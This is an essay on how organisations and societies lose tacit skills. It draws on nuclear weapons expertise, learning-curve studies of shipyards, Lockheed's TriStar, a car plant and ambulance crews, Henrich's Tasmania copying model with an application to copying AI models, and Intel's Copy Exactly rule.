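In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) argued that the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb is largely wrong. Short of a social catastrophe, the physics in textbooks will not vanish. But weapons design also depends on tacit knowledge, which dies with the people who have it unless they train successors. In a fuller version, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they suggest that a break of about two generations might be enough to lose this knowledge. A country that wanted the weapons back would still have documents, but it would have to repeat much of the original learning.

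Their main evidence came from interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that only an experienced person could judge when to trust the results. A newcomer with a background in the relevant physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Newcomers learned by working alongside senior designers, who checked their calculations. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but could not, because the subject was "too dynamic". The interviewees thought the country had only about fifty to seventy fully experienced designers in the late 1980s.

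These people had reasons to exaggerate. As MacKenzie acknowledges, some of the testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear tests, and members of a small profession will naturally say that nobody can replace them when their jobs are at risk. The historical evidence therefore matters. The second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, opened in 1952 with access to the first laboratory's documents, yet its first two tests failed. A spy gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of an American bomb, but they still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

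Both examples suggest that documents were not enough, but other factors make it hard to tell how much of the delay was due to missing skill. The historian Michael Aaron Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that Livermore's designers were deliberately trying something new. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in a country that the war had devastated.

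The United States voluntarily paused nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their colleagues came to trust their own calculations more during the pause, especially as senior people left. When testing resumed, it showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. People who lose practice may become more confident because they have fewer chances to find out that they are wrong. Something similar happened with the Astute, when the ministry had the fewest people at the yard just as the project was going wrong.

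Dennis accepts that tacit knowledge matters in weapons work but thinks that lacking it only makes a programme slower and more expensive, with more failures at first. Later builders also know that a bomb is possible, which the inventors did not, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this helps. Before 1945 several governments doubted that a bomb was feasible and committed little money to it. Knowing that something has been done before helps in other manufacturing too. The Fogbank team could keep looking for the fault in its bad batches because somebody had once made good ones. This knowledge helps less when people suspect that the earlier success depended on special materials, as Western physicists did with Moscow's sapphire.

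Dennis also notes that skill can move from people into equipment. When PCR, a method for copying DNA, was new, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but today it buys a machine. People who try to revive an old craft may therefore have less to learn than its inventors did.

The sociologist Benjamin Sims argues that people rebuild tacit knowledge in their working relations, and he objects to treating it as a stock that drains away as individuals retire. His view fits the Astute well, since Barrow recovered by having its staff work with Electric Boat's and by getting its designers and craftsmen to talk to each other again. When somebody has a question about a drawing now, the draftsman goes to the production worker. It also fits Livermore, which trained its own experts after its failures and had about forty of the country's experienced designers by the late 1980s.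 If Sims is right, an institution can survive the loss of particular experts as long as it keeps a group working on related problems.

A group like that needs something to build on, however, and Barrow could turn to a company that had never stopped making submarines. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) draws on studies of abandoned technologies to describe loss as a matter of degree. At first the materials, skills and institutions lie dormant, and people can reconnect them fairly easily. Revival becomes very hard only when these begin to decay, and even then a determined enough state will probably succeed. Still, having the old plans doesn't guarantee much. *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, in Foreign Policy In Focus, quotes a paper by Ford warning that a disarmed state could find it "terribly hard to re-learn" what it once knew.

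The word "uninvention" is therefore too strong, unless the break is very long and related trades disappear as well. MacKenzie and Spinardi have better support for their claim that starting again would be slow and expensive, even for people with good records.

### Why famous cases are a poor sample

Because of how such cases become known, these stories don't support the conclusion that institutions often forget how to make things, or that they nearly always manage to remember.

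An organisation usually finds out that it has lost a skill when it tries to use it again. The loss goes unnoticed if nobody wants the product, and a restart that goes well leaves little to write about. Rocketdyne, for example, stopped making engines for the Delta rocket in 1968 and restarted the line in 1989, after a gap about as long as the one before the Astute submarine. The Space Review mentions the restart in a single sentence, to argue that the F-1 engine could be revived too.

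Suppose that 1,000 production lines close and companies later try to reopen 50 of them. Of those, 45 restart smoothly and five run years late but eventually succeed. Journalists and auditors will write about the five. A reader who knows only those cases will think that every gap in production destroys skill and that every lost skill can be recovered. The 45 smooth restarts contradict the first conclusion, and the second is unsupported because nobody knows whether the other 950 lines could be restarted.

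Another explanation for the high rate of recovery is that the customers for Fogbank, submarines and pits were governments that felt they could not do without them and could pay almost any price. A furniture maker or small foundry that lost a skill would probably drop the product or buy it elsewhere. No navy needed Damascus steel, and it went without a successful revival for generations.

Recovering a skill can mean regaining the original method or only the ability to make the product. MacKenzie gives the example of archaeologists who have taught themselves to make stone tools. The tools look right, but nobody can be sure that Stone Age people made them in the same way. Barrow builds submarines again, but with American methods and software that its old craftsmen never used. For a customer who wants a submarine, this is as good as recovering the old skill, or better, but it is worse for anyone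 who needs an exact replacement for an old part and cannot fully test it.

Even these few cases show that a yard can lose much of its skill without closing, as Barrow did in less than twenty years. They also show that a rich archive does not make a quick restart likely, and that outside experts can speed up recovery only if people elsewhere have kept practising the skill. Researchers cannot use these cases to estimate *ρ*, the share of a skill that survives each handover, or even to tell whether it is usually high or low. For that, they have to measure ordinary workplaces that they chose without knowing whether the skill would survive.

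## How fast do working organisations forget?

The usual way to measure skill in a factory is to count the hours of labour that go into each thing it makes. In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that aircraft makers needed less labour for each successive plane. His figures led to a rule of thumb that labour falls by 20 per cent every time the total number built doubles. Economists write this as a learning curve:

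*L* = *A* · *Eᶿ*

*L* is the labour needed for one unit, *E* is experience, counted as the number of units built so far, and *A* is the labour for the first unit. The exponent *θ* is negative. For a 20 per cent curve it is about −0.32, because 2 to the power −0.32 is 0.8. A shipyard on this curve builds its tenth ship with 48 per cent of the labour of its first, and its hundredth with 23 per cent.

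The formula gives a ship finished ten years ago the same weight as one finished last week. Economists who want to allow for forgetting let old experience shrink each month:

*E*(*t*) = *δ* · *E*(*t* − 1) + *q*(*t* − 1)

Here *t* counts months, *q* is a month's output, and *δ* is the fraction of experience that survives from one month to the next. If *δ* is 1, no experience is lost and the equation reduces to the ordinary learning curve. The loss is called organisational forgetting, but it can happen without any individual forgetting, for example when a beginner replaces a skilled worker.

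*E* is a count of past units, not a measure of productivity. On a 20 per cent curve, a yard that loses half of *E* needs a quarter more labour for the next ship.

Forgetting is very hard to detect while production is steady. A yard that builds *q* ships a month gains experience until its monthly loss equals its monthly gain, when *E* reaches *q*/(1 − *δ*). At a loss of 5 per cent a month, that is 20 months' output. Labour per ship then stops falling, but learning curves flatten even without forgetting. Benkard notes in *Learning and Forgetting* that the same figures could fit a 20 per cent learning rate with no forgetting or a 25 per cent rate with 5 per cent forgetting.

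To tell the two apart, economists need a producer whose output rises and falls a great deal. But a factory that slows down and speeds up again usually has other problems at the same time, such as new staff, new models and late parts. Most of the disagreement about *δ* is over how much of the extra labour those problems caused.

### The Liberty ships

The best-known early estimate is based on American shipbuilding in the Second World War. In four years, 16 yards built 2,699 Liberty ships, which were standard cargo vessels (Thompson 1999, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*). In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple used records of wartime shipbuilding to introduce the formula with *δ*, and concluded that the yards lost experience very fast. The figure usually quoted is 15 to 25 per cent a month. At 15 per cent, a yard that stopped building would have 14 per cent of its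 experience left after a year, and at 25 per cent it would have 3 per cent.

Peter Thompson went back to the original records in the National Archives for *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007). In the abstract, he reports rates of forgetting that are much smaller than earlier ones and "may well be zero". His data let him allow for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to a more complicated ship will need more hours to build it, and a researcher who does not know about the switch will mistake the extra hours for forgetting.

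*The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an online essay, attributes a more precise estimate to Thompson, a loss of 3 to 6 per cent a month. It takes the figure from *The Infinite Alphabet*, a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo. Thompson's abstract does not give this range, which excludes zero, a rate he thought quite possible. The essay adds that a yard at these rates would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true at 6 per cent, but at 3 per cent it would take almost two years.

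In the published version of his earlier paper, Thompson (2001) had already shown that estimates of how fast the yards learned changed when he included new data on their investment in equipment. He also found that part of the apparent gain in productivity came from a decline in quality. A yard can cut its hours per ship by buying machinery or doing worse work, and neither is a skill workers could later forget. If economists misjudge how much the yards learned, their estimates of how much the yards forgot will be unreliable too.

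The wartime evidence therefore gives little support to the fast rates. Thompson had better data than the 1990 study and tried several forms of the learning curve. Still, a rate that "may well be zero" may also be a few per cent a month, which would be enough to matter.

### Lockheed's TriStar

Benkard looked for forgetting in a civilian business, where demand was far less steady. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar wide-body airliners between 1970 and 1984. Output varied from 4 to 42 planes a year as demand from airlines rose and fell. Lockheed gave Benkard its labour figures, which were complete for 238 of the planes.

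The labour needed to build each TriStar fell until plane 112, in the fifth year of production. That plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had needed. Labour per plane then rose to a second peak at plane 181, finished in March 1980. An ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 planes well, with a learning rate of 30 per cent. It fits the full run of 238 planes badly, because the curve can only go down, and the estimated learning rate drops to 18 per cent.

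Benkard considered several explanations besides forgetting. Lockheed's machinists went on strike in the last three months of 1977, but the company was building few planes then, and the second peak in output came more than two years later. Labour per plane was highest at that peak, not when output was lowest, as we would expect if Lockheed had been paying idle workers through the slump. Benkard also tested whether speeding up production was itself costly, and found little effect once he allowed for forgetting.

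Adding *δ* to the curve explained about four-fifths of the variation that the ordinary curve had not. Benkard first estimated *δ* at 0.952. But in 1978 Lockheed began building a version of the plane with a shorter fuselage, and only about 70 per cent of the experience from one version carried over to the other. When he allowed for this, *δ* rose to 0.960, which means that 4 per cent of experience is lost each month and 61 per cent remains after a year.

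That is much slower than the 1990 estimate for the shipyards, though still fast for people who are at work every day. Benkard attributes the forgetting mostly to turnover. When an aircraft maker cuts production, it typically lays people off, and it often cannot get them back when orders return. Lockheed's union contract made this worse. The company had to fill vacancies from within where it could, and in a layoff senior workers could take the jobs of junior ones, so one change could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Individual workers may also have lost some skill, because production was slow and one assembly could take up to four weeks, so they might repeat some tasks only rarely.

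If Benkard is right, the pace of work also affects how much skill a factory keeps. He calculated that the average plane would have needed about 13 per cent less labour if Lockheed had built a single model at 40 a year instead of 20. On an ordinary learning curve, average labour per plane would be the same at either pace for the same number of planes.

### Lost skill or missing parts?

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that studies like Benkard's overstate forgetting because they leave out ordinary disruptions. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the cost of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's rival, in the 1980s, and knew of disruptions that can raise labour costs without anyone losing skill. When a part arrives late, for example, workers may have to leave a gap and come back to it. An airline with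 a grounded plane may also demand a part from an unfinished one on the assembly line, and workers then have to fit a replacement.

*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes two tests by Kleiner and his co-authors. They first looked at costs around strikes at both companies. During the strikes, supervisors and managers worked on the line while the regular workers got out of practice. Costs rose slightly just before and after the strikes, then soon returned to normal. The researchers took this as a sign that individuals had forgotten a little and the organisation almost nothing.

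Strikes are a poor test of Benkard's explanation, however, because they usually last weeks or months and most strikers return to their old jobs. The losses he had in mind happen when people leave for good or move to other jobs. If such turnover causes most forgetting, it is unsurprising that strikes did little damage.

The second test is a bigger problem for Benkard. Kleiner and colleagues built a cost model that included parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft. Without including forgetting, the model closely matched the MD-80's costs, even when they rose as the company increased output to meet new orders. They then applied the model to the TriStar and again found a much smaller role for forgetting. Benkard had tested for the effect of the strike, but he had no direct data on parts shortages.

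Kleiner and his colleagues had no direct data on shortages at Lockheed and had to use a substitute measure, so their result for the TriStar is weaker than the one for the MD-80. Shortages are also most likely when a manufacturer is speeding up after a slump, which is when it has the most new workers. With one production line and one big slump, it is hard to tell whether shortages or new workers raised the labour hours.

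A late part may even be a sign of forgetting at a supplier, a problem VSEL expected before the Astute programme. An economist who studied only the shipyard would blame such delays on parts shortages, even if the supplier's lost skill had caused them.

Benkard's estimate of 4 per cent a month is probably nearer the top of the plausible range for Lockheed than the middle, since any allowance for missing parts would lower it. Kleiner and his co-authors conclude that forgetting is real but less important than earlier work suggested.

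### Where the experience is kept

The results may differ so much partly because the workplaces differ. When workers leave, a plant loses the experience that only they had, but it keeps whatever managers have built into its tools or layout.

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) uses unusually good data on this from a car assembly plant that had just introduced a redesigned car and a new way of working. The data cover nearly 200,000 cars over a year of production and measure defects instead of hours. The average car had about 70 defects in mid-August and about 20 eight weeks later.

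Seven weeks after production began, the plant added a second shift of new workers, whose only training on the line was a week of watching the first shift. They started with slightly fewer defects than the first shift had at the time, and averaged 5 to 10 per cent fewer for the rest of the year. If the improvement had depended on skill the first-shift workers had built up, the new workers should have started with many more defects.

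Levitt and his co-authors concluded that most of what the plant had learned was in its equipment and organisation. Workers wrote problems on their team's whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers came round and fixed those that were worth the cost. Once somebody had adjusted an awkward tool, the next worker benefited without knowing there had been a problem. The same stations tended to cause trouble on both shifts, although different people worked at them. Absences did little harm. Keeping them at the level of the plant's better weeks would have reduced defects by only about 1 per cent.

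This does not mean the plant could have closed for ten years and reopened without trouble. The first shift and the managers who had made the improvements were still there when the second shift began. First-shift defects were about 15 per cent higher while the second shift was getting started, possibly because people who would otherwise have been fixing the first shift's problems were helping the second. Defect counts also do not measure how many hours the newcomers needed.

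The formula can easily produce a high rate of forgetting from the same data. When Levitt and colleagues added *δ* to their learning curve, they got a loss of 3 to 7 per cent a week, or roughly 14 to 28 per cent a month, which is about as fast as the 1990 estimate for the shipyards. But the curve fitted hardly any better, and the estimate from weekly figures was too imprecise to rule out zero loss. The plant also introduced two more versions of the car during the year, and each started with many defects. This pushed up the average late in the year and may have looked like forgetting, much as a change of ship would have in the wartime yards.

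Ambulance crews are at the other extreme. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) studied emergency calls for injuries in Mississippi. It measured performance by the time from the alert until the patient reached hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers send the nearest free crew, so experienced crews do not get systematically easier or harder cases. The records also identified each paramedic, so the researchers could separate the experience of people who had left from that of people who were still there, which Benkard could not do.

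An ambulance company kept about 70 per cent of its experience from one quarter to the next, which is a loss of about 11 per cent a month and leaves about 25 per cent after a year. Paramedics who stayed kept 77 per cent of their experience each quarter, but only 37 per cent of a leaver's experience was still of use to the company a quarter later. At those rates, about 35 per cent of a stayer's experience would remain after a year, and 2 per cent of a leaver's. David and Brachet attribute about 62 per cent of the forgetting to turnover and the rest to fading skills.

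This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring *ρ*, the share of a skill that survives a handover, and *ρ* looks low for ambulance companies. A paramedic's knowledge of fast routes, or of how to judge an injury quickly, does not improve the tools the next paramedic uses. The companies also cannot match crews to cases, so they have few ways to make up for losing a good crew.

Yet this fast forgetting added little time, because the learning curve was so shallow. David and Brachet estimate that a paramedic with 50 per cent more experience was only about 40 seconds faster. If a paramedic took no calls for a year and lost experience at the estimated rate, the average time would rise, by the formula, by about 5 per cent, or a little under two minutes. That may matter a great deal to a badly injured patient, but it is far less than the loss of a whole craft. The damage from forgetting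 depends on *θ* as well as *δ*, so the rate of forgetting alone is not enough to estimate it.

*Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found virtually no loss of knowledge in seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm. This may be because engineers can go back to the drawings and calculations they produce in their normal work, whereas a paramedic who drives well through traffic leaves no such record.

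Some of what these studies count as forgetting may also be obsolescence. David and Brachet point out that when technology changes, old experience loses value even if everybody remembers it perfectly. This probably explains little of the TriStar's case, because Lockheed made few changes to its methods once production was under way. In trades that change quickly, obsolescence could be a large part of *δ*.

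### A yard that stands idle for a year

The labour needed after a break in production depends heavily on the disputed rate of forgetting. Suppose a shipyard on a 20 per cent learning curve closes for 12 months and then starts building the same ship again. Its experience falls to *δ*¹² of what it was, and the labour for the next ship rises by a factor of (*δ*¹²)ᶿ. If the yard loses 25 per cent of its experience each month, *δ*¹² is 0.75¹², or about 0.03, and the factor is about 3. A ship that took 500,000 hours before the break would now take about 1.5 million.

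| Monthly loss | Where the rate comes from | Experience left after a year | Extra labour for the next ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Argote, Beckman and Epple, upper figure | 3% | about 200% |
| 15% | Argote, Beckman and Epple, lower figure | 14% | 87% |
| 11% | David and Brachet, ambulance companies | 24% | 59% |
| 5% | Within the range that Hidalgo credits to Thompson | 54% | 22% |
| 4% | Benkard, allowing for the new model | 61% | 17% |
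| 0% | The rate that Thompson considers possible | 100% | none |

The table applies one learning curve to every rate, which makes the rates easy to compare but can misstate the effect implied by a study's own estimates. When Benkard allowed for forgetting, he also found faster learning, with an exponent of −0.63. Losing the same share of experience raises labour more on a steeper curve, so on his, a year's break at 4 per cent a month would raise it by 36 per cent instead of 17.

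In this formula, a yard that forgets fast also recovers fast, so the top row is less alarming than it looks. At 25 per cent a month, steady production never gives the yard more than four months' worth of experience, so it has little to rebuild. If it could return immediately to its old rate of output, then after three months it would need only about 18 per cent more labour than before the break, compared with about 17 per cent more for a yard that loses 5 per cent a month. Fast forgetting mainly raises the labour needed in normal times. After five years of steady work without a break, the yard that loses 25 per cent a month would need about 2.4 times as much labour per ship as a yard that started on the same curve and forgot nothing, while the yard that loses 5 per cent would need about 1.4 times as much.

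This is also roughly how much a machine learner could gain from perfect retention alone, if it otherwise learned as the yard does. The gain would be very large if the yard forgot 25 per cent a month, and nil if it forgot nothing. The evidence for factories favours the slower rates in the lower half of the table, since Thompson's data were better than those behind the fast estimates, and new workers can take over much of what others have learned, as they did at the car plant. Work like that of the ambulance crews, where skill stays with the person, belongs higher up.

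Even a very low rate of forgetting matters if the break is long enough. At 1 per cent a month, a year's closure would add only 4 per cent to the labour for the next ship, which would be hard to notice among the other problems of restarting. Ten years at the same rate would add 47 per cent. After ten years at 5 per cent a month, a yard that had built a hundred ships would have lost everything it had learned. Its next ship would take as much labour as its first, more than four times what it needed just before the closure. None of these studies followed a workplace through a ten-year closure, and the gap before the Astute was almost twice that long.

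## Why have whole societies lost skills, and what would error-free copying change?

A factory can lose skill when production slows or workers leave. A few societies also seem to have lost useful skills over many generations, even though a society never closes and its older members go on teaching the young.

### Tasmania

People walked from Australia to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas covered the land they had crossed and isolated the islanders until Europeans arrived some ten thousand years later. At that time, the Tasmanians made about two dozen kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets and sewn canoes.

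The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that the Tasmanians had once had some of the missing tools. His clearest evidence is bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. People had probably used some to make warm clothing. The Tasmanians whom Europeans met wore loose wallaby skins and rubbed grease on their bodies, while their neighbours across the strait had possum-skin cloaks. Tasmanian stone tools, however, had become somewhat finer.

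The share of bone tools at Rocky Cape fell slowly, from a quarter to a sixteenth over 3,000 years. That is about 120 generations, so a loss of little more than 1 per cent per generation would account for it. The share is only a rough guide to skill, since people may have wanted fewer bone tools. But if it did follow skill, then *ρ*, the fraction of skill that survives each handover, was about 0.99, and nobody alive at the time would have noticed the decline.

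The evidence for other losses is weaker. Fish bones vanish from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and the islanders were later astonished to see Europeans catch fish and refused to eat them. But one researcher thinks the older bones came from the guts of seals that people had butchered, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop. He considers the old claim that the Tasmanians could not make fire uncertain at best.

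Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up these things because they were better off without them. Grease may have protected them better than clothing, and seals and seabirds may have been better food than fish. The anthropologist Dwight Read made a broader objection in 2006, that the Tasmanians' technology was adequate for their way of life.

Henrich had already compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which is ten degrees further south. People there also lived on seals, birds and shellfish in a cold, windy climate, but they had sewn clothing, bows, nets, barbed spears, and canoes with paddles. Tasmanian women often had to swim beside their rafts and pull them along. The comparison makes it hard to believe that all these tools were useless in Tasmania's climate. Any one of them may still not have been worth the trouble, so the objection is more convincing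 for a single item, such as fish, than for the whole list.

### The Polar Inuit

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of north-west Greenland lost skills much faster. Their ancestors arrived in the thirteenth century with kayaks, large skin boats and whaling harpoons. They were cut off from other people from the seventeenth century, and when the British explorer John Ross met them in 1818, they believed they were alone in the universe. By then they had no kayaks, bows or leisters (fishing spears).

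In the 1860s about 16 people from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, came to live among the Inughuit. *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) quotes one of these immigrants, who recalled in 1903 that they had taught the Inughuit to build kayaks and hunt from them, to shoot reindeer with bows, and to spear salmon. Reindeer and salmon had been plentiful before the immigrants arrived.

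The dates do not fit well with the usual explanation, that an epidemic killed the people who knew how to make these things. Hastrup and her colleagues write that epidemics brought by foreigners were probably one reason the population fell from 140 in the 1850s to about 100 in the early 1860s, but the tools had been gone for decades by then. *Life around the North Water ecosystem* (2018), a companion paper, puts the loss well before the nineteenth century and connects it with isolation, a shrinking population and the need for wood. There may have been an earlier epidemic that nobody recorded.

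A shortage of wood would have stopped people building kayaks even if they knew how, and the knowledge would then have died with the last builders. As with Fogbank, a missing material can look like a missing skill. Wood was available again by the 1860s, when the immigrants arrived. But a wood shortage cannot explain every loss. The immigrants also taught the Inughuit to build snow houses with long entrance tunnels, which need only snow. And they adopted the Inughuit sledge because it was better than their own. The Inughuit, a small group, had lost several skills while keeping at least one in very good order, much as the Tasmanians improved their stone tools after they stopped making bone ones.

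### A model of imperfect copying

Henrich's model explains how a society can lose its harder skills and keep its easier ones even if everyone tries to learn from the best person available. In the model, *z* is a person's skill at some task, and *N* is the number of people who learn it from one another. Each learner in the next generation copies the most skilled person in this one. The typical copy falls short of the original by *α*, and copies vary by *β*.

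Henrich models the variation with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Most learners end up less skilled than the person they copied, but a few do better through luck or experiment. If the curve peaks at *m* and has a spread set by *β*, the average skill is *m* + 0.577*β*, and the best of *N* people will on average have a skill of *m* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*), where ln is the natural logarithm.

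The best person is therefore ahead of the average by *β* ln *N*, which is what a generation gains by choosing its teacher well. The average copy falls short of that teacher by *α* − 0.577*β*, which is what it loses by copying badly. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the gain minus the loss:

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill declines if this is negative, which happens when *N* is below

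*N*\* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

If *α*/*β* is 7, the threshold is about 616 people. With *β* set to 1, a pool of 1,000 learners gains about 0.5 units of skill per generation, while a pool of 100 loses 1.8.

Henrich estimated *N* for Tasmania at about 800. He began with 4,000 inhabitants, halved that because men and women did different work, then excluded children and people too old to take up new practices. Before the sea rose, the pool had also included people on the mainland. The table shows what happens to four skills of increasing difficulty if the pool shrinks from an illustrative 4,000 to 800.

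| Difficulty (*α*/*β*) | Smallest pool that keeps the skill | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| 6 | 227 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.7 |

Only the hardest skill declines. Henrich's example is making the bone-tipped arrows of Tierra del Fuego, which took 14 steps and seven tools, and a small mistake could ruin the result. The model also explains why lost tools might never return. A gifted Tasmanian could have reinvented one, but later copies would have got worse again.

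The equation uses only the logarithm of population, so population size has a fairly weak effect. A fall from 4,000 people to 800 lowers the highest sustainable value of *α*/*β* from 8.9 to 7.3. Nobody has measured *α* or *β* for bone tools, although Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would try. Without those figures, the model can show only that isolation could have caused the losses.

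The Inughuit don't fit the model well. If the proportion of learners was the same as in Tasmania, their population of 140 included about 28 learners, enough to sustain skills only up to a difficulty of 3.9. Yet they still had dog sledges and harpoons, which the Tasmanians lacked. Perhaps these tools are easier to copy than they look, or perhaps two centuries of isolation were too short for them to disappear.

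### Does the number of people matter?

Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 laboratory experiment on the effect of group size by the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and his colleagues. They had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. In each of 15 rounds, a player could draw a simple arrowhead or a more complex fishing net. The researchers then counted the groups in which nobody was still drawing the net in the last round.

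| Group size | Groups that had stopped drawing the net | Share | Share expected if players acted independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 of 15 | 53% | 64% |
| 4 | 5 of 12 | 42% | 41% |
| 8 | 2 of 12 | 17% | 17% |
| 16 | 1 of 12 | 8% | 3% |

Larger groups kept the net more often, but Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, concluded from the same data that members of larger groups had performed worse than members of small ones. A group of 16 has many more chances than a pair to include someone who can draw the net. Andersson and Read calculated that even more of the large groups would have kept it if their members had been as capable as those of small groups.

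The last column of the table comes from *Derex et al. reply* (2014). Derex and his colleagues estimated that a player alone would have an 80 per cent chance of drawing only the arrowhead at the end. The chance that all *n* members of a group do so is then 0.8ⁿ, which is close to what happened. Players in larger groups were also slightly more likely to draw the net, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

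The reply answers the claim that large groups did worse, but its 80 per cent figure comes from the same players, so the good fit is not strong independent evidence. The calculation also weakens the support for Henrich's model. If players in effect acted independently, large groups kept the skill because more people had a chance to keep it, whereas in Henrich's model learners in large groups benefit from having a better person to copy. The game also had no new generation of learners, so it did not test how a skill passes from one generation to the next.

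Evidence from real societies is mixed. Mark Collard and his colleagues found that, among 45 food-producing societies, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. They found no such relationship among 34 hunter-gatherer societies, which are the better comparison for Tasmania. In 2016 Krist Vaesen, Collard and two others argued more broadly against the population explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. Henrich and several co-authors replied that the critics had ignored findings that link population size to innovation rates and language complexity.

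Henrich can also reply that *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, including those in neighbouring groups, so a census of one society may miss most of them. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to refute because few records show who learned from whom.

The evidence on isolation is somewhat better than the evidence on population size. Henrich cites a comparison of 23 foraging peoples in which the Tasmanians and the Tiwi tied for the simplest food-getting tools. The Tiwi lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. In 1912 W. H. R. Rivers reported that the people of the Torres Islands in the Pacific had only flimsy bamboo rafts that were no use for fishing. Their ancestors must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, and the islanders had the materials to build better boats.

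### Copying without error

The dispute over population matters less for exact copying, because a skill that loses nothing at each handover does not need a large population to sustain it. With *α* and *β* both zero, Henrich's equation gives Δ*z* = 0 for any value of *N*. The threshold disappears, and a single person or machine is enough to keep the skill forever. But copying no longer improves the skill either, because exact copying removes lucky mistakes as well as harmful ones. If learners start at different levels, copying the best one raises the rest to that level, and then nothing changes. Henrich mentions that *α* and *β* are zero for perfect replication but does not consider what would follow, so this is an application of his model, not his own claim.

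In a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Henrich that AI systems could build up knowledge far faster than people because they can copy everything they know. Henrich saw great potential in this, but said that "a huge number of innovations are mistakes" in which somebody copied incorrectly and got something better. He also worried that a practice copied too faithfully might no longer work a decade later, when everything around it had changed. He said one remedy would be to keep many different versions.

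With exact copies, improvement has to come from deliberate changes, such as experiments or further training. This can work better than relying on mistakes, because the original is still there if a change fails. In Henrich's model, each generation has to learn from the previous one's copies, good or bad. Suppose a developer stores a skilled model's weights and makes 100 copies, then changes each copy in a way that is as risky as human imitation, with *α* = 7 and *β* = 1. Each copy has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of surpassing the original. The chance that at least one does is 1 − *e*^(−100 × *e*^(−7)), or about 9 per cent. If none does, the developer keeps the original.

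The stored skill never gets worse, and it improves about once in eleven rounds. A hundred human learners with the same *α* and *β* would lose 1.8 units every generation. But the developer needs a reliable way to tell which copy is best, because choosing a worse one would bring the losses back.

Having every copy adopt the current best version at once is also risky, because the copies may all go on to explore the same ideas. Derex and Robert Boyd tested something similar with a game in which players combined ingredients to make a remedy for a virus. Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology* reports that players who shared everything did not always produce the more complex technology. A developer can avoid this problem by letting some copies work separately for a while.

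Exact copying would help most with skills that very few people practise. In Henrich's model, the sixty or so experienced American weapons designers of the late 1980s could sustain skills only up to a difficulty of about 4.7, and five practitioners of a craft only up to 2.2. These figures are only illustrative, because designers and craftsmen also learn from documents and from their own work. But a small trade that depends on imitation is unlikely to recover what it loses each time the skill is passed on, and exact copying would prevent that loss.

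## How do institutions keep tacit skill alive, and is AI weakening the chain?

No institution can copy a skill exactly, but the chip maker Intel came close by copying whole factories, including details whose effects nobody could explain.

### Copying the factory

In the mid-1980s Japanese companies were beating Intel at manufacturing. Craig Barrett, who ran Intel's factories and later the company, described the problem in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009). Half a dozen plants supposedly used the same technology, but each manager had chosen different equipment and recipes, so moving a product from one plant to another was almost impossible.

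Chips are made in a long series of steps that affect one another. As circuits shrank, factors once too minor to matter, such as air pressure and rinse-water temperature, began to change the result. In one case the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. Engineers opening a new plant liked to improve the process at the same time, so if the chips came out badly, they had to work out which change had caused the problem. With one generation of chips, a reliability problem held up a new factory for three months, and its yield (the share of chips that work) took about a year to match the original plant's.

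Around 1991 Intel adopted the opposite rule, "Copy Exactly!", which required engineers to copy everything that might affect the process unless this was physically impossible or a change offered an overwhelming advantage. They copied the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them, and Barrett said that even the paint and the tiles were the same. If an engineer asked to use a pump with fewer bends in its vacuum line because the pressure would be the same, Intel would refuse. The pressure might match under ideal conditions but differ in other weather or once the equipment had aged.

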